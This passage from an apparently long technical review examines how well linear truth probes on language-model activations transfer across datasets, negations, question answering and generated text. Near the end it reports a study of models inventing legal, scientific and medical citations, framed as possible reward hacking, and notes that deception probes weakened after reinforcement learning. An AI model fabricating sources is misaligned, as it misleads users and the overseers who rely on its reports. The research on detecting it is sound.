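In the first row, wording predicts the truth of the translations no better than a coin toss, so the probe's 0.97 must draw on what the model computed. Garg expresses this as the share of the available room that the probe recovers:

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor) = (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.94

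He sets the ceiling to 1 because the truth of a statement follows from the statement and knowledge of the world.

The second row rules out a different shortcut. Both the training and test sentences contain "not", but recognizing the word isn't enough because half of the negated translations are true. Probability doesn't help either, since it is strongly negatively correlated with truth in this set. The probes still score 0.96 and 0.99. This is better evidence of a general signal than the translations result alone, although both tests use only short template sentences about uncontroversial facts.

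Chance is a better comparison than the floor for the third row, because every city-country pair in the cities set reappears in the negated set with the opposite label. The selected classifier had memorized some of these pairs, which led it to the wrong answer on the negated sentences. Garg notes that a linear classifier, which memorized less, scored 0.47. The 13B probe transferred partially, at 0.75, while the 70B probe ranked many negated statements backwards, at 0.37, against the general trend of better transfer in larger models. Apparently f⁻ was stronger than f⁺ in the 70B activations that Marks and Tegmark used. Since the balance shifts from layer to layer in the 13B model, the 70B score may reflect the chosen layer more than the model as a whole.

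The last row has the most extreme floor because its two sets contain the same pairs of numbers. A classifier that looks only at the numbers and is right about "ninety-one is larger than fifty-two" must be wrong about "ninety-one is smaller than fifty-two", so near-perfect accuracy on one set means near-zero accuracy on the other. The 13B probe's 0.07 is close to that result, which suggests that the probe had learned the order of the two numbers and very little about truth.

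The 70B probe scored 0.55, which is far above the floor but only just above chance (0.50), so there is hardly any transfer. Garg compares raw scores in such cases instead of dividing by the available room, because a floor well below chance means that the cues have reversed. The ratio here would be 0.55, which would misleadingly suggest that transfer was half successful. Plots for the 70B model showed the two sets separating along a common direction, so a usable direction seems to exist, but training on "larger than" alone fails to find it. A probe trained on both sets scored 0.97 on translations.

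A baseline like this can support a claim or overturn it. Garg applied the same method to published probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations. The probes scored 0.94 to 0.98, and a classifier given only the words scored 0.92 to 0.98.

The floor has limits. A better text classifier might raise it, as Garg points out, and it only covers cues that can be learned from the training sentences. Sentences about Spanish don't contain the association between Beijing and China, but the model learned all kinds of associations in training, and a probe that relied on them could easily beat the floor. Sets in which association and truth conflict, such as the negated ones, are a better test for reliance on association, and rewording the statements tests another kind of surface cue.

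### Mass-mean probes and logistic regression

The two versions of *The Geometry of Truth* differ on which probe transfers better. In the first, Marks and Tegmark reported that mass-mean probes generalized slightly better on average than logistic regression and CCS. In the final version, from August 2024, they reported that mass-mean probes did worse than the other two in the 7B model and about as well in the larger models. The later finding covers three model sizes, so it's safer to rely on.

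There was a reason to expect an advantage. Suppose that the true and false activations form two bell-shaped clouds with the same covariance C. Marks and Tegmark prove that, with unlimited data, logistic regression then finds the direction

C⁻¹(m⁺ − m⁻)

which is the mass-mean direction multiplied by C⁻¹. This factor suppresses whatever varies most among the training statements, and the suppression is only useful if the same thing varies in the test statements.

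In a two-dimensional example, truth moves an activation along (1, 0), sentence length moves it along (1, 1) with a variance of 1, and each coordinate has random noise with a variance of 0.1. The mass-mean direction is then proportional to (1, 0), and the logistic-regression direction is proportional to (1.1, −1), about 42 degrees away. Logistic regression classifies the training data better because one unit of length changes its score by only 1.1 − 1 = 0.1, compared with 1 for the mass-mean score. If length is constant in the test data and some other feature moves activations along (0, 1), one unit of that feature changes the logistic-regression score by −1, nearly as large a change as one unit of truth would cause, and has no effect on the mass-mean score.

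Either recipe could do better on real test data, depending on which features the test data share with the training data. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, the two effects seem to have roughly balanced out.

The mass-mean direction did have a clear advantage when Marks and Tegmark used it to change a model's answers. They gave the model two labelled translation statements and then a new one, followed by "This statement is:". While the model processed the new statement, they added the probe direction to the activations if the statement was false and subtracted it if it was true. They scaled the direction so that adding it once moved the probe's output from its value for an average false statement to its value for an average true one. An effect of 0 means the model's preference between "TRUE" and "FALSE" didn't change, and an effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently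 as it labelled true ones. The table gives the effects for false statements.

| Training set | Logistic regression, 13B | Mass-mean, 13B | Logistic regression, 70B | Mass-mean, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities, negated cities | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Larger than | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Larger than, smaller than | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
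| Probable and improbable text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

The mass-mean direction is stronger in every row, by a wide margin in the 13B model, although the two kinds of probe classify the translations about equally well. Classification accuracy is evidently a poor guide to whether a direction affects the model's output.

Two of the results complicate a simple interpretation. Adding "smaller than" to the training data improved the classification of translations but cut the mass-mean effect in the 13B model from 0.71 to 0.26. And the direction from the control set, which has no truth labels, worked nearly as well as the truth directions. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because probability and truth are closely correlated in the translations. If so, an intervention test on translations cannot distinguish a truth direction from a probability direction. Negated translations would have been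 a more demanding test, because the two directions should push the model towards opposite answers on them.

### Scoring what a fine-tuned model takes to be true

Researchers have begun to use such directions as measuring instruments. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) tested whether a model's expectations about its users change after training on invented documents about them. They made four copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and trained each further on about 12,000 synthetic news articles, policy briefs and forum threads. Each copy's documents showed people mostly using chatbots for a different purpose: to help others, to exploit others, to advance their own legitimate interests, or simply to get a task done.

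When asked what it believes, a copy might repeat its training documents without representing them as true. Kumar and colleagues therefore fitted a truth direction on the original Qwen3-32B, before the extra training, using 354 statements about cities, 354 Spanish translations, and their negations. They followed Bürger and colleagues' method and took activations at the last token. They then applied the direction unchanged to each copy's activations for claims about chatbot users. Each copy scored claims from its own documents as more true than claims from the other three sets, and the result held when the researchers negated the claims.

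This is a long transfer, from Spanish vocabulary to human motives and from one model to altered copies of it. Because all the copies process the same sentences, differences in wording can't explain why a claim scores higher in one copy than in another.

The interpretation is still less secure than for cities. We can check a probe's output on a statement about where Baghdad is, but we have no known answers for what a model has come to believe about its users. Further training also makes the claims more probable to the model, which would raise the probe scores if the direction partly tracked probability. Fitting the direction on negated as well as affirmative statements reduces this risk, because probability and truth don't match on the negated ones. The copies' stated answers shifted in the same direction as the probe scores, which makes it more likely that the probe measured a real change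 in what the models represent as true.

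## One probe trained on more than forty datasets

Marks and Tegmark improved transfer by training on statements together with their opposites. Liu and colleagues extended this idea by pooling dozens of datasets. They reasoned that a probe trained on many datasets has to rely more on what the datasets share. If such a probe also worked on new tasks, that would be evidence for what they call a universal truthfulness hyperplane, a single boundary between correct and incorrect text. Most of their experiments use LLaMA-2-7B-chat, Meta's 7-billion-parameter chat model.

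### The datasets and their false answers

The collection has 49 datasets grouped into 17 tasks, such as topic classification and reading comprehension. Fourteen of the tasks, with 41 datasets, are used for training. The other eight datasets are used for testing and cover short-answer questions, summarization and sentence completion. The total seems to count each of Azaria and Mitchell's six topics as a separate dataset, so the collection is slightly less varied than one would expect from 49 datasets.

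Each example is a text that ends in an answer, with a label for whether the answer is correct. Many of the answers don't state a fact about the world, such as "Positive" after a film review or "Yes" after a question about whether two sentences mean the same thing. The probe therefore learns something broader than whether a statement is true, closer to whether an answer fits its input.

For most datasets, Liu and colleagues took incorrect answers from the options or labels that came with the data. Eight datasets had only correct answers, so the researchers altered the data or had GPT models write false versions.

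| Source of the false answer | Datasets | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Another option | Yes/no and multiple-choice sets, including SciQ, Story Cloze, HellaSwag and CoPA | A wrong option replaces the right one |
| Altered attributes | E2E NLG, which turns data into sentences | The sentence stays the same, but some of the data it should describe change |
| GPT-3.5 | WebNLG, also data into sentences | The model changes some of the facts and writes a new sentence |
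| GPT-4 | Natural Questions, TriviaQA, SQuAD, HotpotQA, CNN/Daily Mail, XSum | The model writes a plausible but false answer or summary |

For example, a TriviaQA question asks which sport the MacRobertson Shield is played in. The right answer is croquet, and the false one is curling.

### A probe built from attention heads

LLaMA-2-7B-chat has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, and each head outputs 128 numbers per token. Liu and colleagues first trained a small probe on each of the 1,024 heads, using the pooled training data and the last token of each text. They tested every small probe on 100 validation examples from each of the 41 training datasets and kept the best one or two heads for each dataset. The final probe takes the outputs of all the selected heads, joined into one vector. They also tried keeping only the 64 numbers per head with the largest weights.

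They tuned these choices only on the training tasks, so the reported scores aren't inflated by the kind of selection that raised Azaria and Mitchell's best-layer averages. Probes on attention heads beat probes on whole-layer activations by at least three percentage points, although they searched a wider range of settings for the heads.

With two heads per dataset, the input could have up to 10,496 numbers (41 × 2 × 128), more than twice the 4,096 in one layer's activation. The "hyperplane" is a boundary in this joined space, so finding one is a weaker claim than finding a single truth direction at one layer. Suppose that head A outputs +1 for correct answers and −1 for incorrect ones on task 1, and 0 on everything else, while head B does the same for task 2. The probe A + B is perfect on both tasks, even though the model has no signal shared between them. On a third task both heads output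 0, so the probe performs at chance. A high score on the training tasks is therefore no evidence of universality, and the argument for it depends on the cross-task results.

### From one dataset to forty-one

For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained a probe on TruthfulQA alone, a dataset of questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Researchers had often used it to train truth probes. The next table compares average accuracy on the eight test datasets. "Asking" means prompting the model to judge whether an answer is correct, and "probability" means labelling an answer correct if the model assigns it a high enough probability.

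| Method | Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | TruthfulQA | 54.44% |
| Mass-mean probe | TruthfulQA | 50.71% |
| Probability | Threshold from another task | 60.92% |
| Asking | A few examples in the prompt, for most datasets | 64.76% |
| Logistic regression | 41 datasets, other tasks | 69.24% |
| Mass-mean probe | 41 datasets, other tasks | 70.47% |
| Fine-tuned model | 41 datasets, other tasks | 77.67% |
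| Logistic regression | All 49 datasets | 79.06% |

The logistic-regression probe trained on TruthfulQA scored 82.28% on held-out TruthfulQA questions. It scored 54.44% when transferred to eight other datasets, about 28 points lower. A probe can reach 79.06% on those eight datasets when they are part of its training data, about 25 points more than the transferred probe.

Part of this collapse may come from the threshold. Liu and colleagues call an answer correct when θ · h is at least zero, and they report accuracy but no AUROC. On HellaSwag, the mass-mean probe trained on TruthfulQA scored 50.98%, and so did a model fine-tuned on TruthfulQA. On CoPA both scored 50.00%. We would expect matching scores like these if both methods gave every example the same label, in which case we could not tell from the accuracy how well the probe ranks the answers.

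The pooled probes did much better, which must be because of the pooling, since the model and the test data are the same. Adding datasets from the test task, but not the test dataset itself, made little difference. Logistic regression rose from 69.24% to 71.36%, while the mass-mean probe fell slightly to 69.50%.

Unlike probing, fine-tuning changes the model itself. Liu and colleagues treat the fine-tuned model as a rough upper bound for their probes. When they applied the probes, without refitting, to the fine-tuned model's activations, accuracy rose from 69.24% to 75.16% for logistic regression and from 70.47% to 74.46% for the mass-mean probe. They conclude that fine-tuning made correct and incorrect answers easier to separate along a direction that already existed. But the fine-tuning used the same 41 datasets as the probes, so it may also have strengthened any misleading cues that the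 probes had learned from them.

### The gain over simply asking

On average, the pooled probes outperform asking the model by 4.5 and 5.7 points. Averaging the scores by test task shows which tasks account for the gain.

| Test task | Asking | Logistic regression, other tasks | Mass-mean, other tasks | Logistic regression, all 49 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-answer questions (3 datasets) | 69.5% | 70.7% | 71.0% | 74.9% |
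| Summarization (2) | 66.5% | 72.3% | 73.6% | 93.0% |
| Sentence completion (3) | 58.9% | 65.7% | 67.9% | 73.9% |

The probes gain less than two points on short-answer questions, the task closest to what most people mean by truth. Nearly all of their advantage comes from summaries and sentence endings.

The gain also varies between models. In Mistral-7B, the mass-mean probe scored 77.11% across tasks, nearly 13 points above the better of the two baselines. In LLaMA-2-13B-chat, it scored 73.88%, only 1.23 points above asking the model, and logistic regression scored slightly below asking. Mistral-7B is a base model, without the further training that teaches a chat model to follow instructions, so its poor answers may be weak evidence of what its activations contain. From the smaller LLaMA chat model to the larger one, the score from asking rose by almost eight points and the mass-mean probe's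 score by about three.

A shared boundary could exist even if the probe does only slightly better than asking the model, since a model that judges answers well when asked presumably computes something a probe could detect. But in that case the probe adds little evidence about hidden knowledge, and a user who wants to detect errors in LLaMA-2-13B-chat would lose little by asking the model instead.

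### Clues in the false answers

In the summarization datasets, every correct summary came with the original dataset and GPT-4 wrote every false one, so a probe could separate them by style. This may be why accuracy on summaries is so high when the probe's training data includes examples from the test dataset. Logistic regression's accuracy on XSum rose from 65.64% to 90.20% when Liu and colleagues added XSum's own training examples. The same step added about 3 to 7 points on the six datasets outside summarization.

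Misleading cues may also explain another result. Adding CNN/Daily Mail, the other summarization dataset, to the training data lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy on XSum from 78.66% to 58.20% and the mass-mean probe's from 75.82% to 67.66%. Both datasets pair real summaries with false ones that GPT-4 wrote from the same instructions, so we would expect training on one to help with the other. The methods may instead have learned a cue specific to CNN/Daily Mail, such as the typical length of its summaries, that was misleading on XSum.

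Such clues can also carry over from training tasks to test tasks. GPT-4 wrote the false answers for SQuAD and HotpotQA, which are in the training data, and for Natural Questions and TriviaQA, which are in the test data. The training data also contain versions of Natural Questions and TriviaQA in which GPT-4 expanded the right and wrong short answers into full sentences. These "long answer" questions count as a separate task, so the "cross-task" test on short answers involves a rather small change of task.

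This cannot explain the whole result. The wrong sentence endings are options from the original datasets, and the probes beat both baselines there by at least six points on average. Only a few of the 41 training datasets contain text by GPT models, so an authorship cue would have limited influence on the pooled direction. Liu and colleagues did not report a wording-only floor like the one Garg later computed for Marks and Tegmark's datasets.

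### What "universal" means at 70%

The probe trained on all 49 datasets scores 29 points above chance. The probes trained only on other tasks score 19 and 20 points above chance, about two-thirds as much. That fraction rises to between 75% and 80% without the summaries, whose in-domain scores probably reflect writing style. By the same measure, the TruthfulQA probe recovered only about 15%.

An accuracy of 70% could mean two quite different things. Suppose the model knows the answer to 40% of the questions and knows nothing about the rest. A perfect truth direction would then get the first group right and half of the second, for a total of

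0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70

A direction that relies on some cue loosely related to truth, and is right 70% of the time on every kind of question, would get the same score. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model's knowledge limits what a probe can detect. But they did not sort the test questions by whether the model can answer them, which would be needed to tell whether the errors come from such a cue or from gaps in the model's knowledge.

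They describe the results as "positive signals" for a universal hyperplane but leave open whether the model uses the direction when it writes. *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (2025) repeats that criticism and adds that collecting so many datasets is expensive, even when each contributes only a few examples. The evidence suggests that many tasks at least partly share a signal, but it does not show that this signal is the main way the model represents correctness on any one of them.

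### Training on one dataset at a time

A 2024 blog post reported an informal comparison on LLaMA-2-13B-chat in which each probe was trained on a single dataset, rather than a pool, and tested on the others. Combining 18 datasets, eight fitting methods and ten layers gave about 1,500 probes, each trained on 400 questions. The datasets came from three earlier research projects, including Burns and colleagues' work on CCS and Marks and Tegmark's statements.

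Of the probes from layer 13 onwards, 36% recovered more than 80% of the available accuracy on other datasets. The figure excludes earlier layers because probes from the first nine did poorly. Recovered accuracy is the transferred probe's accuracy divided by the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the test dataset. For most datasets, the probe only had to score the right answer above a wrong answer to the same question. This is easier than Liu and colleagues' test because it needs no threshold and anything the two answers have in common cancels out.

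The ratio makes weak transfer look better than it is, because guessing already gets half of the pairs right. If the reference accuracy is 95%, a guessing probe "recovers" 50 / 95 = 53% of it. A probe that recovers 80% has an accuracy of 76%, and its share of the room above chance is

(76 − 50) / (95 − 50) ≈ 58%

If the reference accuracy is only 62%, guessing recovers 81% of it. According to the post, the reference accuracies looked sensible on inspection, so such a low reference was probably rare. The 36% still overstates how many probes transferred well.

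The best probe, a mass-mean probe trained on DBpedia at layer 21, recovered 92.8% on average. In DBpedia, the model reads a short text and picks which of two topics it belongs to. Training on this task worked better than training on facts about cities, which is surprising but fits the idea that the probes detect whether an answer is correct rather than whether a statement is true. Changing only the layer, the method or the dataset gave nearly as good results, so the best probe was not a lucky exception.

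Marks and Tegmark's statement sets mostly transferred worse, both as training and as test data. However, statements about cities joined by "and" made good training data, while those joined by "or" did not. Dividing out the covariance of the activations helped in-domain but hurt transfer, as Marks and Tegmark had also found.

Transfer was also better among datasets from the same research project, which share a format. In one group, for instance, each prompt ends with the words "The probability of the answer being plausible is". A probe may therefore have transferred partly because the test prompts looked like the training prompts.

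TruthfulQA's false answers are often ones that people commonly give, so the dataset can test whether the probes detected more than probable text. Of the probes that recovered more than 80% elsewhere, 94.6% did better on TruthfulQA than probability alone would explain. Many still did worse than prompting the model to judge the answers.

### More datasets or more examples

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the improvement came from variety or quantity. Average cross-task accuracy generally rose as they increased the number of training tasks step by step to 14. With a single training task, the fine-tuned model did worse than the probes, but with a varied collection it did much better.

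Adding tasks also adds examples, so this experiment alone can't show which of them caused the gain. A second experiment kept all the datasets and varied the number of training examples from each. Ten examples per dataset (410 in total) gave about the same accuracy as 800 per dataset (up to 32,800 in total), so the quantity of data cannot explain much of the gain from adding tasks.

The method needs more than ten labels per dataset, though. The probes also depended on heads that Liu and colleagues had selected with 100 labelled validation examples per dataset, which brings the total to at least 4,510 labels. They used further labelled examples to tune the settings. Variety may also help because a larger set of tasks is more likely to include one that closely resembles a test task, as HotpotQA resembles the short-answer questions.

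More labels do help in other settings. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes with between 32 and one million labels on 20 models, including seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Their truth dataset consists of pairs such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps". The pairs cover 37 kinds of relation between a subject and an object, and the test relations do not appear in training. Probe error (1 − AUROC) falls with more labels until it reaches a floor, which is lower in larger models. With a million labels, their more elaborate probe, which reads every layer and token, had an error of 0.18 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 0.056 in the largest.

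For a linear probe on the last token, they describe the remaining distance to the floor, as a fraction of the distance from chance, with

Bᵍ / (Bᵍ + (D√N)ᵍ)

where D is the number of labels and N is the model's size in billions of parameters. For Qwen2.5, the fitted values are B = 304 and g = 0.61. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this predicts that 410 labels leave about 32% of the distance, while 32,800 labels leave about 3%. On Wu and Wei's data, then, the increase that did nothing for Liu and colleagues would have removed most of the remaining avoidable error.

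The difference probably comes from the kind of test. Wu and Wei test their probes on new relations, but the sentences are still short factual statements from templates. More labels give a more precise estimate of a direction that is useful for both training and test data. When the training and test tasks differ more, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments, a precise estimate of the training direction helps less, because the remaining error comes from the difference between the tasks. Wu and Wei did not vary the number of sources, so their results don't show how much variety matters.

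Two other studies suggest that variety helps. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a probe trained on word definitions transferred better than one trained on city locations, and attributes this to the definitions' wider range of topics. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on several kinds of truth together did well on all of them. The number of examples can also matter. For probes that detect deception, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) found in *Telling FIBS* that results kept improving as the training set grew to about 153,000 examples. Every training set drew equally from the same 28 families of data, so the gain came from quantity rather than variety. However, a probe trained on a mixture of tasks can still fail on a task outside it. Azizian and colleagues found widespread failures between tasks when the labels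 came from the model's own answers.

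## From true and false statements to question answering

Many of the datasets in Liu and colleagues' pool consist of questions paired with answers. It would take less work to train a probe only on short true and false sentences, which are easy to write and label, and then use it to check a model's answers. Three studies have tried this on very different kinds of answers, with results ranging from useful transfer to none.

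### Negation, model by model

The most favourable results come from *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. Bao and colleagues trained probes on Bürger and colleagues' collection of single statements about six topics, from animals to Spanish vocabulary. They compared logistic regression, a mass-mean probe, a small neural network like Azaria and Mitchell's, and a linear support vector machine (SVM), which chooses the boundary with the widest gap between true and false examples. For each language model, they used the layer where true and false statements lay furthest apart relative to the spread within each group.

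They first asked whether the earlier failures on negated statements came from the probes or from the models. They trained probes on affirmative statements about a topic, tested them on the negated versions of the same statements, and counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

| Model | Topics with successful transfer to negated statements |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
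| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Mistral-7B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

Probes did better on more capable models, and from Llama-2-13B-chat onward the four kinds of probe gave nearly the same results. Bao and colleagues therefore conclude that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann reported came from the models, and that only capable models have a consistent truth direction.

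The trend supports the first claim better than the second. An AUROC of 0.55 would count as a success, so the table doesn't show how well the probes transferred. Bürger and colleagues' analysis implies that a probe trained only on affirmative statements can fail even when a shared direction exists. The trend also has exceptions. For example, Marks and Tegmark's transfer from cities to negated cities was worse in LLaMA-2-70B than in the 13B model.

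Probes also transferred to statements joined by "and" or "or", by the same low standard. In Llama-3.1-8B, "or" was harder than "and" for animals, chemical symbols and translations.

### From a sentence to a question with an answer

To test question answering, Bao and colleagues trained probes on all the single statements, affirmative and negated, and applied them to Llama-3.1-8B. Their first test set was MMLU, which contains multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They took 50 questions per subject and paired each with its correct option and one wrong option. The model processes the question, the four options and a final line such as "Answer: B", and the probe uses the activation at the last token, which is only a letter. This activation is useful only if the model has connected the letter to its option and compared the option with its stored knowledge.

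The second test set was TriviaQA, where the model answers the question itself in a few words, such as "york" for the birthplace of Judi Dench. Both the form of the text and its author therefore change. Bao and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question.

The probes transferred to both sets and generally did better when the prompt began with solved examples. On MMLU it hardly mattered whether those examples were right, since five correct ones had almost the same effect as two correct ones followed by three wrong ones. The probe's score seems to depend on the final question and answer, and the examples may help mainly by showing the model what format to expect.

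Probes trained directly on MMLU usually had a lower AUROC than probes trained on statements, the reverse of the usual pattern. The MMLU probes had about 3,990 training examples (70% of 5,700), fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of an activation. With so few examples, a hyperplane can almost always separate them perfectly, however we label them, so a probe can fit its training labels without finding anything general. An in-domain score is a useful reference for a transfer score, but a transfer score can exceed it.

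### Answers that depend on a supplied document

A model often has to answer from a document in its prompt, and then a correct answer is one the document supports. Bao and colleagues tested probes in this setting with science questions (SciQ), yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and one-sentence news summaries (XSum). The probes trained on plain facts transferred to all three, and most were more accurate when the prompt listed the possible answers or included solved examples.

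This is weaker evidence for a general truth signal than it seems. SciQ's passages explain real science, so the answer a passage supports is normally also true. A probe that tracked only real-world facts would do well without using the passage. To separate what is true from what the passage supports, researchers would need passages that contain false claims. The summaries have a different weakness, since the correct ones come from the original dataset and the false ones from a separate collection of summaries that people had marked as unfaithful.

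### Using the probe to filter answers

A user who wants to filter answers needs a probability that can be trusted as well as a good ranking. A probe is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are correct. Bao and colleagues measured this by sorting the answers into ten equal groups by predicted probability and averaging the gap between each group's mean prediction and its share of correct answers. They also computed the Brier score

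(1/N) Σ (p − y)²

where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better on both measures, and a probe that always predicts 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25.

The SVM did best overall on accuracy and calibration. Its raw output isn't a probability, so Bao and colleagues fitted an extra step to convert it into one. Solved examples improved accuracy more reliably than calibration, which improved only for the SVM on TriviaQA.

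Good calibration alone doesn't make a filter useful. Of the TriviaQA answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave after 20 examples, 55.29% were correct. A probe that assigned 0.5529 to every answer would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't separate correct answers from wrong ones. The SVM did better. It gave 80.26% of the answers a probability above 0.5, and 64.06% of those were correct. The rest of the table can be calculated from these three percentages.

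| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled true | 51% | 29% | 80% |
| Labelled false | 4% | 16% | 20% |
| All answers | 55% | 45% | 100% |

The filter keeps 93% of the correct answers, and about four in five of the answers it removes are wrong. But it removes only about 35% of the wrong answers, so more than a third of the answers it keeps are still wrong. A higher threshold would remove more wrong answers, but also more correct ones. Bao and colleagues did not compare the probe with simpler filters, such as keeping the answer that the model gives most often in its 20 attempts.

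### Falsehoods that the model finds plausible

In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio and colleagues addressed a problem with Azaria and Mitchell's dataset, which contains absurd falsehoods such as a claim that zebras fly. They first repeated the original experiment with 20 classifiers per layer and got nearly identical results. They then used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, to help rebuild the false statements.

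For each fact, they put every alternative value from the table into the sentence and computed the perplexity of each version. They kept a fact only if the true version was among the 10% with the lowest perplexity, as a rough sign that the model knew it. They then sampled a false version from those with perplexity at most about 10% higher than the true one's. For "Tantalum has the symbol Ta", the original false version used "Cs" and the new one used "Tm".

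The table gives Llama 2-7b's accuracy at layer 16 on topics that the classifier had not seen in training.

| Held-out topic | Original training, original test | Original training, plausible test | Plausible training, plausible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 92% | 89% | 93% |
| Inventions | 88% | 79% | 80% |
| Chemical elements | 70% | 68% | 66% |
| Animals | 79% | 58% | 63% |
| Companies | 87% | 78% | 83% |
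| Average | 83% | 74% | 77% |

Average accuracy fell by about nine points, even though the new sets leave out facts that the model seemed not to know. Part of the original score probably came from implausible false statements. The comparison is rough, because the new cities set also omits an easy kind of sentence and the animals set has only 116 sentences. Still, most of the signal remained. The new false statements often had lower perplexity than the true ones, so a classifier that relied only on probability would have done badly.

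### Sentences that the model wrote

For the second dataset, Servedio and colleagues had the model write both the true and the false sentences. They asked it each TriviaQA question ten times, requested full sentences, and had GPT-4o mini compare every answer with the reference answer. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly about half the time, assuming it had some knowledge of those facts. One such question produced both "Guinevere was married to Arthur" and "Lancelot was married to Guinevere".

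Classifiers trained on Azaria and Mitchell's statements did poorly on these sentences, and choosing a better threshold did not reliably help. They were 49% to 54% accurate on sentences that Llama 2-7b wrote in response to TruthfulQA questions, depending on the layer and the data split. On sentences from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, they were 44% to 61% accurate, depending on the layer and the topic.

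Classifiers trained on generated sentences did no better than the transferred classifiers. They scored 49% to 52% on TruthfulQA and 49% to 56% on SQuAD, and averaged at most 59% on TriviaQA, which supplied almost 5,000 sentences. Because in-domain scores were also low, the experiment shows that these sentences are hard for this type of classifier. It doesn't show that the model represents generated text along a different direction.

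The classifiers also performed poorly on paraphrases. One of them correctly labelled "Roquefort cheese is made from sheep's milk" true, but it also labelled the cow's milk version true, with more confidence, and labelled "The milk of sheep is used to make 'Roquefort Cheese'" false.

The way the researchers selected questions probably explains much of the gap between these scores and the TriviaQA results of Bao and colleagues. Suppose that a model gets half of its questions right 90% of the time and the other half right 20% of the time. A probe that only recognizes the easier questions would accept every answer to them and reject every answer to the rest. Its accuracy would be

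0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85

although it never distinguishes a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. Servedio and colleagues remove this advantage, because each question in their set has about as many right answers as wrong ones. Bao and colleagues kept all the sampled answers, so their probe may have gained from recognizing easy questions. The models also differ. Servedio and colleagues used OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, and the latter is one of the two models whose probes failed on all six topics in the negation test.

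A model that is right half the time might also be guessing between two candidates, and then its activations would contain little for any probe to detect. Mistakes by the GPT-4o mini judge would lower the scores further, and Servedio and colleagues acknowledge that their labels need more human checking.

### Invented citations

The clearest failure of transfer involves references that models make up. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested open models on 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine, with hypotheses and an analysis plan registered before the models answered anything. The study used citation databases and a language-model judge with web access to check whether each cited work existed.

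For the probing experiment, Naboulsi used Tülu-3-8B, a further-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B. Its answers contained 2,363 invented and 2,224 real citations that could be located and labelled. The general truth probe was a logistic regression trained on about 4,000 true and false statements built from TruthfulQA and SciQ. Naboulsi chose the probe's layer using held-out statements, on which the probe had an AUROC of 0.947. The citation probe was also a logistic regression, trained on half of the citations and tested on citations from other questions. Both probes used activations averaged over a citation's tokens rather than taken at a single position.

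| Probe | AUROC on generated citations |
|---|---|
| Trained on true and false statements | 0.434 |
| Trained on citations from other questions | 0.886 |
| Trained to predict how readily the base model cites anything for the question | 0.522 |

The AUROC of 0.434 is probably noise rather than a sign that the probe ranks citations the wrong way round. When Naboulsi shuffled the training labels and refitted the probe 20 times, the scores ranged from 0.398 to 0.625, and 30% of them were at least as far from 0.5 as 0.434. The truth probe never scored above 0.528 on citations at any layer.

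Under the registered plan, such a result counts as a failure to transfer, not as evidence that the model lacks a signal. The citation probe supports this interpretation because it scored about 0.45 higher using activations from the same layer. Labelling errors can't explain the gap, since both probes had the same labels. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a similar pattern in deception probes. After a model's reinforcement learning, probes from another domain got worse, while probes trained in the test domain remained effective.

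It is less clear what the citation probe detects. The difficulty control in the third row of the table scored near chance, which suggests that the probe is not detecting difficulty, although the difficulty measure had only five levels. Wording or subject could still contribute. Across the study's first twelve models, the judge labelled 57% of the legal citations it examined as real, compared with 27% of the medical ones, so even a probe that only recognized legal citations would probably beat guessing. Recognizing legal citations would be unlikely to produce a score of 0.886 by itself, but a wording-only baseline would show how much of the score depends on the activations. Naboulsi claims only that a signal correlated with fabrication is present, not that the model knows a citation is fake. The result also comes from a single model, run from a compressed copy of its weights, because the 70B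 model in the registered plan was too large for the available hardware.

### What changes between a statement and an answer

The tests differ in what text the model processes, which tokens' activations the probe uses, who wrote the text, and what the label means.

| Test | Text | Activation | Author | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bao, negation | One sentence | Last token | Researchers | The sentence is true |
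| Bao, MMLU | Question, options, a letter | The letter | Exam writers | The option is correct |
| Bao, TriviaQA | Question, a few words | Last token | The model | The answer is correct |
| Bao, documents | Document, then an answer or summary | Last token | Dataset authors, or other sources for false summaries | The text fits the document |
| Servedio, plausible falsehoods | One sentence | Last token | Template, with a value the model finds plausible | The sentence is true |
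| Servedio, generated sentences | One sentence | Last token | The model | The sentence matches a reference answer |
| Naboulsi | Citation within a longer answer | Average over the citation | The model | The cited work exists |

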